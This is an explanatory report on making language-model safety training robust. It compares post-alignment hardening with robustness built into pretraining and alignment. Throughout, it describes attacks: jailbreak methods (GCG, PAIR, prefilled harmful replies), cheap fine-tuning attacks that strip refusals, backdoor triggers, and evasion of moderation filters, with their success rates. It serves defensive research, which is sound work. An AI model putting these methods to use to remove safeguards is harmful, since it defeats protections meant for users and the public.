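# Hardening a language model after alignment versus building robustness into its training

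## What are the two approaches, and how are they compared?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually train it further so that it answers helpfully and refuses dangerous requests, such as for help making a weapon. Hostile prompts can get around that safety training, and later training by somebody else can undo it. Small random changes to the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) can also partly undo it. Researchers have responded in two ways. Some take a model that is already aligned and train it further to make its safety behaviour harder to remove. Others change the earlier training so that the model is robust when it first comes out.

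### The training pipeline

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large text corpus. Developers often end it with a shorter phase on selected data, which goes by several names. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) divides pretraining into stable training and "annealing", in which developers favour high-quality data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "mid-training" stage made up of several annealing phases. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that is smaller than the first and larger than the second. Midtraining is most simply counted as the last part of pretraining.

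Post-training is everything after that. It normally starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The model is then trained on preferences or rewards, for instance with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, or with reinforcement learning (RL). The alignment stage is the part of post-training that teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

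Post-training took much less time than pretraining for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put the whole training run at about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining, including midtraining, took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same sequence of stages for a more recent open model.

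| Stage | Material | Amount in Olmo 3 32B | Approach that acts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, code, scientific papers | 5.5 trillion tokens | Built-in robustness |
| Midtraining and long-context extension | Selected mathematics, code and question answering; long documents | 100 billion tokens per run for each | Built-in robustness |
| Instruction tuning and alignment | Example answers, preferences, rewards | About 9 days | Built-in robustness |
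| Hardening stage | Harmful examples, simulated attacks or noise | Not in the recipe | Hardening |
| Fine-tuning by others, after release | Whatever the user chooses | Varies | Neither |

The border between pretraining and post-training is soft. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, to prepare the model for post-training.

Work on pretraining can be as simple as data filtering, which removes documents on an unwanted subject. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combine filtering with rewritten versions of harmful web pages and with refusal dialogues. *DETER* (2026) leaves the subject in the data but trains the model to assign it low probability while ordinary pretraining continues. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, instead add a short refinement to a model after aligning it. Their alignment run took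 1,147 seconds and the refinement 152. Hardening is appealing largely because of its smaller scale. Anyone with an aligned model and a few GPUs can try it, whereas a change to pretraining has to wait for the next pretraining run.

### Where the literature draws the line

"Post-hoc" has two common meanings in this field, and the same method can be post-hoc under one but not the other. Maini and colleagues apply the term to everything after pretraining, and the post-hoc techniques they list are standard alignment methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), DPO and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) makes the same division, between safety pretraining and safety post-training. Liu and colleagues make the division later, treating alignment as the ordinary first step and their own method as a "post-alignment stage"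 applied to the aligned model.

Some papers use "post-hoc" even more loosely. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing defences, uses it for methods that repair a model after fine-tuning has damaged it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) uses "post-hoc defenses" to cover both repair and advance hardening. A claim that post-hoc safety is brittle could therefore be a criticism of RLHF or of a repair tool, depending on who makes it.

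The term "alignment-stage defence" doesn't distinguish the two approaches either. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, since updated), a survey, sorts defences by whether they act during pretraining, alignment or fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning. Its alignment group includes two methods that start from an aligned model: RepNoise, which scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful text, and TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It also includes Vaccine and Booster, which start from an unaligned model and change the alignment process.

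The two approaches can be distinguished by whether the robustness comes from a separate training run on an already aligned model. If it does, that run is a hardening stage, as with RepNoise and TAR as the survey lists them. If the robustness comes from pretraining or the alignment run itself, with nothing added afterwards, it is built in, as with Vaccine and Booster. The classification depends on how an algorithm is used, so the same algorithm can fall into either group. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a test suite for defences of this kind, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used Booster as a hardening stage by applying it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned.

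### Four threats

A hostile prompt, or jailbreak, leaves the weights alone. The attacker rewrites or disguises a request until the model complies.

Random perturbation changes a model's weights or internal activations without aiming for a particular effect. The most common example is quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory. Liu and colleagues measured how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised the compliance rate from 10.7% to 21.0%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 67.8% to 65.3%. Quantizing the activations to 4 bits as well raised compliance to 25.7% but lowered accuracy to 56.0%. Quantizing only the weights is arguably more worrying, because people deploy models that way and the model still works well.

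Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, for example to make a model a better mathematics tutor. It can weaken refusals by accident. A fine-tuning attack weakens them deliberately, or teaches the model what its safeguards were meant to withhold. Huang and colleagues treat the two as one threat that varies with *p*, the fraction of the training data that is harmful, with benign fine-tuning as the case *p* = 0. The distinction still matters for a defender, because someone who weakens refusals by accident does not search for the settings that do the most damage.

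Fine-tuning attacks matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The attacker chooses the data, learning rate, optimizer and length of training, can try again after a failure, and works where the developer can neither see nor intervene. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences which act during or after fine-tuning only work if the developer controls the fine-tuning. With open weights, the developer can rely only on protections added before release. The developer of a closed model is in the same position if its weights are stolen.

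A provider that keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning through its own service has more options. It can screen uploaded data, fix the training settings, mix safety examples into the customer's data, limit how far the weights move, and repair the model afterwards. None of these is fully reliable. Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model that passed 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless and discarded 3.64% of harmless ones. At that rate, 10,000 harmful examples would leave about 770 in the training set, and attackers have since disguised their data to get past such filters. Repeating the whole alignment stage after every customer's job would be expensive and could undo some of the fine-tuning the customer paid for.

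### The measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies under a given attack. It depends on how many tries the attacker gets and on who judges the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the usual definition, under which a request counts as a success if any of up to *K* responses passes the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 1% chance per try, 90 tries raise the chance of success to roughly 60% without any improvement in the attack itself.

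The choice of judge can affect the measured ASR even more. In the same study, attacks that translate requests into less common languages had an average ASR of 96.0% when a keyword search for refusal phrases judged the responses, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were useful. On one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

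The StrongREJECT score is an attempt to fix this. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model decide whether a response refuses, then rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Any refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Against human ratings of 1,361 responses, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average on the same 0 to 1 scale, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that it performed consistently well, on two datasets.

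The choice of score affects the comparison because the two approaches often target different things. Refusal training targets a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when asked, while data filtering targets its knowledge. A model that never learned a subject may answer a dangerous question without refusing but get everything wrong. A keyword judge would count that as a successful attack, while StrongREJECT should give it a low score, at least if the judging model can recognize that the answer is useless.

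Researchers also measure tamper resistance by how much fine-tuning, in training steps or tokens, an attacker must do before the safeguard fails or the missing capability returns. Steps are the weaker unit because each is one update of the weights on one batch of data, and batch sizes vary. For example, 100 steps with batches of 64 examples use eight times as much data as 100 steps with batches of eight. *DETER* counts the tokens needed to teach the defended model the subject and divides by the number needed for a model pretrained on data with that subject filtered out. A ratio above 1 is a demanding standard because the defended model must be harder to teach than the filtered one.

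The last measure is capability cost, the loss on ordinary tasks that a safeguard causes, including refusals of harmless requests. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning can miss these refusals. Maini and colleagues, for example, report no loss on standard benchmarks but a modest rise in over-refusal. Related terms are broader. The "safety tax" in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes how complicated a method is to implement, and the "alignment tax" in *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on capability control, also includes development time and computing. Those burdens matter, but they should be assessed separately, because a defence can be easy to apply and still ruin the model, or the reverse.

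An attack can also make a model less capable. A model badly damaged by fine-tuning may stop refusing requests but still be of little use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the highest StrongREJECT score that an attack reaches while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

### What a successful defence must do

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that connect these measures. It assumes an attacker whose training budget is too small to train a comparable model from scratch. Let *f*(*t*) be the measured harmfulness of the defended model after *t* steps of harmful training, and φ the highest harmfulness the defender will accept.

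- **Resistance.** Strong resistance means that *f*(*t*) ≤ φ for every *t*, however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance means that *f*(*t*) stays below φ for as many steps as possible, ideally for more than the attacker can afford.
- **Stability.** The defended model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one.
- **Generalization.** The defence holds against harmful data that the defender did not have. The easier version uses new examples from the same domain. The harder one uses another domain: defend with toxic text, say, and attack with harmful question answering.
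- **Trainability.** Harmless fine-tuning still works, and takes a similar number of steps. This condition is optional, but a model that nobody can adapt gives honest users a reason to break the defence.

Huang and colleagues use "stability" to mean performance on the customer's task after fine-tuning, which is closer to what this report calls trainability. They acknowledge that their framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, and that it assumes the model was safe to begin with and so does not deal with jailbreaks. The framework is still in use. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) assumes the same kind of attacker, one who controls the training settings and has a budget, and tests its defence both for fine-tuning services and for open weights.

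The resistance condition depends almost entirely on when we stop counting the attacker's training. For example, suppose two hypothetical defences, A and B, protect the same model with 8 billion parameters. The attacker trains on batches of 4,000 tokens, and "full recovery" means an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, the level an undefended model reaches under the same attack.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
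|---|---|---|
| ASR after 100 steps | 5% | 40% |
| ASR after 250 steps | 90% | 45% |
| Steps to full recovery | 250 | 5,000 |
| Tokens to full recovery | 1 million | 20 million |

A is far better on ASR at 100 steps, but B is better by a factor of 20 on tokens to full recovery. A resists almost perfectly at first and then fails abruptly, while B starts to fail early but weakens slowly. A is the right choice for a fine-tuning service that caps every job at 100 steps. Open weights have no such cap, so B's lead matters more there, though perhaps not very much. Training uses roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 20 million tokens require about 10^18 operations. That takes less than an hour on one H100 GPU at ordinary efficiency and costs under $2 at the hourly price that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3.

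## Why does ordinary safety training come undone?

Ordinary safety training often lasts fewer than ten steps, compared with 250 for Defence A in the example above. Researchers discovered this in 2023 and have since proposed several explanations. Much of the argument for moving safety into earlier training is based on these explanations.

### The early demonstrations

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers on a five-point scale. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on ten examples raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2, ten examples raised that share from 0.3% to 50.0% in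 five training steps, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, got similar results on eight models from five organizations with 100 examples and one GPU-hour, and the models still answered ordinary questions properly.

The training data didn't have to look harmful. Training on ten examples that had no toxic content, and that no moderation tool flagged, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses to 87.3%. One pass over Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers not designed to weaken safety, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Mixing in refusals helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's share was still 23.0% after training on 100 refusals and 100 harmful examples.

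Those models are long obsolete, but the problem remains. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) still describes safety loss from harmless data as the harder case to prevent, because there is nothing harmful to filter out. It lists several proposed causes, including similarity between the fine-tuning and alignment data. Another is that fine-tuning pushes aligned models out of a "safe basin", a region of weight space where small changes do little harm.

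### The first few tokens

Probably the best-known explanation comes from a team with several of the same members. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that alignment mostly changes how a response begins. They took a harmful request *x* and a harmful answer *y*, and compared what the aligned and base models predicted at each position *k* of the answer:

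D(*k*) = Σ π_aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*_<*k*) × log [π_aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*_<*k*) / π_base(*v* | *x*, *y*_<*k*)]

The sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and *y*_<*k* is the answer up to that point. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In a made-up example, the aligned model gives refusal a 99% probability and compliance 1% at the first token, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%, so the divergence is about 2.2. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives a 2% chance of switching to a refusal and the base model gives 1%, so the divergence is about 0.004.

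Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B both showed this pattern, with the divergence high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The opening words also had a large effect on the rest of the response. The base Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned version almost never answered harmfully on its own, but did so 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

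Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would have written next.

The same idea may explain why fine-tuning works so fast. When researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the largest updates came from the first few tokens, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training on harmless data also raised ASR mostly in the early steps. Ten steps on Samsum, a dialogue summarization dataset, raised it to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. The researchers suspect that aligned models tend to open with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!",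 whereas the task data go straight to the answer, and that this mismatch produces large early updates that also disturb refusals.

One result in their appendix supports this guess. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, with no other defence, cut the attack success rate after Samsum training from 23.4% to 3.8%. Some of the damage from harmless data may therefore come from careless training settings. The same change did nothing against the 100 harmful examples.

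Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and tried to explain it. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that a base model can already finish a refusal once given the beginning. If the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient at that position is smaller than a constant times √(2ε), so there is little left to learn and training concentrates on the opening. But the proof needs ε close to zero, and in real Llama models the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The proof therefore describes a plausible tendency but doesn't show that real alignment must be shallow.

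There is also evidence that the shallowness lies more in what models write than in what they represent internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses. The internal activations at those markers separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the response went on. So an aligned model can have a strong internal signal of harm well into an answer and still continue it.

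### A wrapper over capabilities that remain

A second explanation concerns capabilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models on artificial tasks where they knew exactly what skills the models had. They trained one model to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The model could therefore keep counting *a* and add one.

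Fine-tuning apparently added a small transformation that hid the model's ability to count *a*s without erasing it. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, and a simple linear classifier could still read the number of *a*s from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call this transformation a "wrapper". If refusal is also a wrapper, a model that refuses to explain something still knows it, and an attacker needs only to remove the refusal.

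They also trained small language models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out, then trained them to use twists again. The control was a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. Two of the fine-tuned models make the fairest comparison because they started level with the control, with twists in 12% of stories. After 30 steps of retraining, they used twists in 56% and 44% of stories, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, against 44%. The control caught up by 3,000 steps, but the fine-tuned models' head start shows that fine-tuning had hidden the skill without removing it.

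Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models at learning rates well below those of pretraining, as is normal in practice. At the higher of their two rates, the old skill was sometimes harder to recover. Wrappers may therefore result partly from the low learning rates that developers use to preserve the model's other abilities.

Work on larger models supports a weaker version of the claim. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts to see which weights carried refusal. Weights from the MLP layers, which process each token separately, transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as weights from the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Blocks in the middle of the network mattered most. But copying more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals, which wouldn't happen if refusal were a removable part with its own fixed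 effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that some refusal behaviour is modular, but that this doesn't make safety as a whole "merely an appended filter".

### Drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation based on the amount of data. They treat a language model as a compressor of everything it has trained on, and ask what happens when a small new dataset disturbs it. Under their assumptions, the fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

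|D_pretraining| × Δ_pretraining ≈ |D_alignment| × Δ_alignment

Here |D| is the size of a dataset, and Δ is the change in KL divergence between the model's distribution and that dataset's. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further, and call the property "elasticity".

For example, a model might have 1 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion tokens of alignment data. If later fine-tuning moves it away from the pretraining data by 0.001, it moves away from the alignment data by about 1, a thousand times as far. With 10 billion tokens of alignment data, it would move away from the alignment data by 0.1.

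Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained them on one another's outputs. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one always gave a lower loss than the reverse, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier checkpoints may just have produced text that was easier to predict. In the other, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

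This is the least secure of the three explanations. The theorem depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation, and they didn't test elasticity over a full run of pretraining and alignment. The second experiment also fits poorly with the formula, which seems to imply that more alignment data should make a model harder to change. They respond that a model further from its pretraining distribution reverts more strongly.

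The formula also doesn't include when the model was trained on each dataset. Taken literally, it implies that using more safety data is better, whether early or late in training. Pretraining is the obvious place to put billions of tokens of safety data, but a large enough alignment stage should work as well.

### Training a model to recover

If alignment is shallow because the training data never show a refusal after a harmful beginning, the obvious remedy is to add such examples. Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and then a refusal *r*. The training minimizes

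α × E[−log π(*r* | *x*, *h*_≤*k*)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(*y*′ | *x*′)]

The first term teaches the model to refuse even after *k* harmful tokens. The second preserves its usual answers *y*′ to harmless requests *x*′. They set α to 0.2. They set *k* to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise to a random number from 1 to 100.

They intended this as a change to alignment data, but Meta had not published Llama-2's alignment pipeline, so they applied it to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 256 harmful requests. They therefore tested a hardening stage, although people often cite the work as a case for better alignment from the start.

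| Attack | ASR before | ASR after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt (GCG), HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples at varied settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples with a secret trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
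| Fine-tuning on Samsum (harmless) | 23.4% | 2.1% |

This is a large gain for so little data, and performance on ordinary requests dropped only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The results are best for the attack that most resembles the training, where the harmful openings are well within the 100 tokens the model was trained on. Protection is also good against harmless fine-tuning but weak against hostile fine-tuning, after which the model complies with 55% of harmful requests.

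Lyu and colleagues found a further gap when they retrained Llama-2-7b-Chat with a version of the same method. When they placed 50 tokens of harmful text at a random point inside a refusal, the model continued harmfully in 22.3% of cases, compared with 9.0% when the same amount came at the start. The 22.3% rate is still far below the 80.4% for ordinary refusal training, so recovery transfers, though imperfectly. Their own method tries 32 random positions for each training example, picks the one where the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains it to refuse from there. This cut the rate to 3.4% for harmful text at a random point, and the rate for harmful text at the start was 11.0%.

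Qi and colleagues have a separate proposal for hostile fine-tuning, which changes the fine-tuning objective itself. Their loss for each token *y*_*t* is

−(2/β_*t*) × log σ(β_*t* × log [π(*y*_*t*) / π_aligned(*y*_*t*)])

where σ is the sigmoid function, π is the model during fine-tuning and both probabilities depend on the preceding text. The effect is to multiply the ordinary gradient by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the model moves away from its aligned starting point. A larger β makes it shrink faster. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model. With β = 2, the weight is about 0.02 and learning at that position has nearly stopped. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the constraint falls almost entirely on the first five tokens.

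With this objective, training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's ASR to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Summarization scores were almost as good (50.1 against 51.7), but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. Applying β = 2 to every token was slightly safer but reduced mathematics accuracy to 2.1%, while using β = 0.1 throughout gave almost no protection. These results are better evidence for the shallow-alignment explanation than the divergence curves are, because they show that holding the first few tokens in place is enough to preserve most refusals. The gradual increase in learning rate also mattered, since ASR was 29.1% without it.

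Like other defences that act during fine-tuning, it does not protect models with open weights. Combining it with recovery examples did not consistently improve results.

### Can a late intervention be deep?

All of this suggests that ordinary alignment will be shallow, but it doesn't show that late training has to be. Developers usually do post-training without recovery examples and with weak gradients at later tokens, low learning rates and small datasets, but they can change all of these.

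Some safety training already affects more than a response's opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on preferences in stages instead of all at once. Over positions 20 to 100 of unsafe responses, this suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as much on average as standard DPO. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to assess a request before deciding how to respond, and the largest divergence then appears around the decision instead of the opening words. This moves the safeguard more than it deepens it, because the divergence fades again after the decision.

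The post-training method also affects how refusal works inside the network. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models on similar data with different methods. Imitating refusals and learning from preferences both produced a refusal signal that peaked in particular layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Training on written reasoning about whether a request was safe produced a signal that rose gradually through the network. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on a set of disguised and direct harmful requests was 34.3% with imitation, 6.7% with reasoning and 1.2% with preferences. But the preference-trained model refused 34.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. No method produced refusals that were both spread through the network and easy to correct, with little loss of capability.

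These results concern depth along a response or across a network, which is different from surviving further training. The recovery examples made refusals much deeper along the response, but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still undid most of the protection. A hardening stage for open-weight models probably has to train against fine-tuning directly, and none of the three explanations proves that this can't work.

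Safety training can be shallow even when it starts in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites shallow alignment and elasticity as reasons to start there, but also shows how safe data can produce unsafe behaviour. The researchers built an artificial world of drugs and effects, then removed all text that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm but kept ordinary descriptions of side effects. The model still inferred which drugs would cause a given harm, and gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the researchers supplied the start of its reply and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both figures close to zero, but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Starting at the very beginning of pretraining isn't always safest either. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*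 (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the safest models under ordinary decoding were often those whose interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through.

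## What does adversarial training add to an aligned model?

Each round of adversarial training searches for an attack that works on the current model, then updates the weights so that the model responds safely to that attack. Lyu and colleagues used a simple form of this when they tried 32 positions for a piece of harmful text and trained the model on the worst one. Researchers have used adversarial training mainly against hostile prompts, where it often helps a lot. There is much less evidence on whether it helps against fine-tuning.

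### The min-max objective

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write the standard objective in roughly this form:

min_θ Σ max_δ L(*g*(*f*(*x* + δ)), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The sum runs over training examples, each with a request *x* and a safe response *y*. The model has weights θ and consists of early layers *f* followed by later layers *g*. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give the safe response. The attacker adds a change δ, of size at most ε, to the request.

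In the inner maximization, the attacker holds the model's weights fixed and finds the change that does the most damage. The defender then solves the outer minimization, holding that change fixed and adjusting the weights so that the model still gives the safe response. The search then starts again, because the old attack may no longer be the worst one.

Suppose a request has three wordings, and the model gives harmful answers to them 1%, 5% and 60% of the time. Random selection would choose the 60% wording for training only a third of the time, whereas adversarial training selects it first. If the update cuts that rate to 3%, adversarial training selects the 5% wording next.

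The inner search is difficult for language models because text is discrete. An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they could change a pixel's brightness, so gradients don't directly give a better prompt.

### Training on optimized prompts

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, took on the slow search directly with a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). Their attacker was GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens in a prompt. GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them throughout training. Each of the 500 training steps had three parts:

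1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations.

Every 50 steps, they also reset 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Producing 4,000 attacks from scratch, eight for each step, would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours.

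The loss for an attack prompt *x* is

−log(1 − *p*(*t* | *x*)) − log *p*(*r* | *x*)

where *t* is the harmful text that the attack aims for and *r* is a fixed refusal. The "away" term on the left is about 2.3 when the model gives the harmful text a 90% probability, and about 0.1 when it gives it 10%. The "toward" term on the right rewards refusal. An ordinary instruction-tuning loss preserves the model's usefulness.

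Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, although people often describe it as a defence for aligned models. Their model learned to follow instructions and resist attacks in the same run, so it is an example of built-in robustness.

GCG succeeded against the adversarially trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller for attacks that did not resemble GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later reported a 7.8% success rate for GCG but 59.9% for PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Supplying the start of a harmful reply worked 46.9% of the time.

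The loss of capability from adversarial training is hard to measure. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mazeika and colleagues gave the R2D2 model 6.0 and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model 6.5. Zou and colleagues also gave R2D2 6.0 but gave Mistral's model 7.6, a gap about three times as large. They also found that R2D2 refused 10.6% of harmless requests from real users, while Mistral's model refused 2.0%. The two models had different instruction tuning, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

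### Perturbing hidden activations

Casper and colleagues avoid the search over text by moving the attack inside the model:

min_θ Σ max_δ L(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attacker changes the activations that the early layers produce. Activations are continuous, so the attacker can find these changes with ordinary gradient methods. LAT can expose failures for which nobody has found a prompt, but some of the training is wasted on internal states that no real prompt would produce.

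In text experiments, Casper and colleagues damaged Llama-2-7b-chat by training it on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text and planting eight backdoors (hidden triggers that cause a chosen response). They then used latent adversarial training (LAT), training the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing one early layer. LAT suppressed undesirable text at least as well as perturbing the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. It was better at removing backdoors on one dataset and worse on the other. Some settings of both methods strengthened the backdoors. The experiments didn't test jailbreaks.

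Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did test jailbreaks, using a more specific attacker. Casper and colleagues' attacker makes the safe response unlikely, which could simply produce nonsense. Sheshadri and colleagues' attacker makes a particular harmful answer *y*′ likely:

min_δ L(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*′), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

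The attacker perturbs activations in four layers, only at the prompt's token positions. The outer update then trains the model to refuse despite that perturbation. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original ones.

This was a true hardening stage because it was applied to models that were already aligned, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Llama 3 experiment compared ordinary refusal training, which used R2D2's "away" and "toward" terms, with the same training plus attacks on both embeddings and deeper activations.

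| Test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training plus embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, ASR | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, ASR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of harmful reply supplied, ASR | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG, ASR | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge), accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Ordinary refusal training accounted for most of the drop in attack success for GCG and supplied openings. The adversarial part roughly halved the remaining success rate for supplied openings, reduced the remaining rate for GCG by a larger fraction, and reversed the increase for PAIR. It lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, while compliance with harmless requests stayed at 99.8%. The absolute success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks were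 errors by the automated judge. But they still found jailbreaks by hand.

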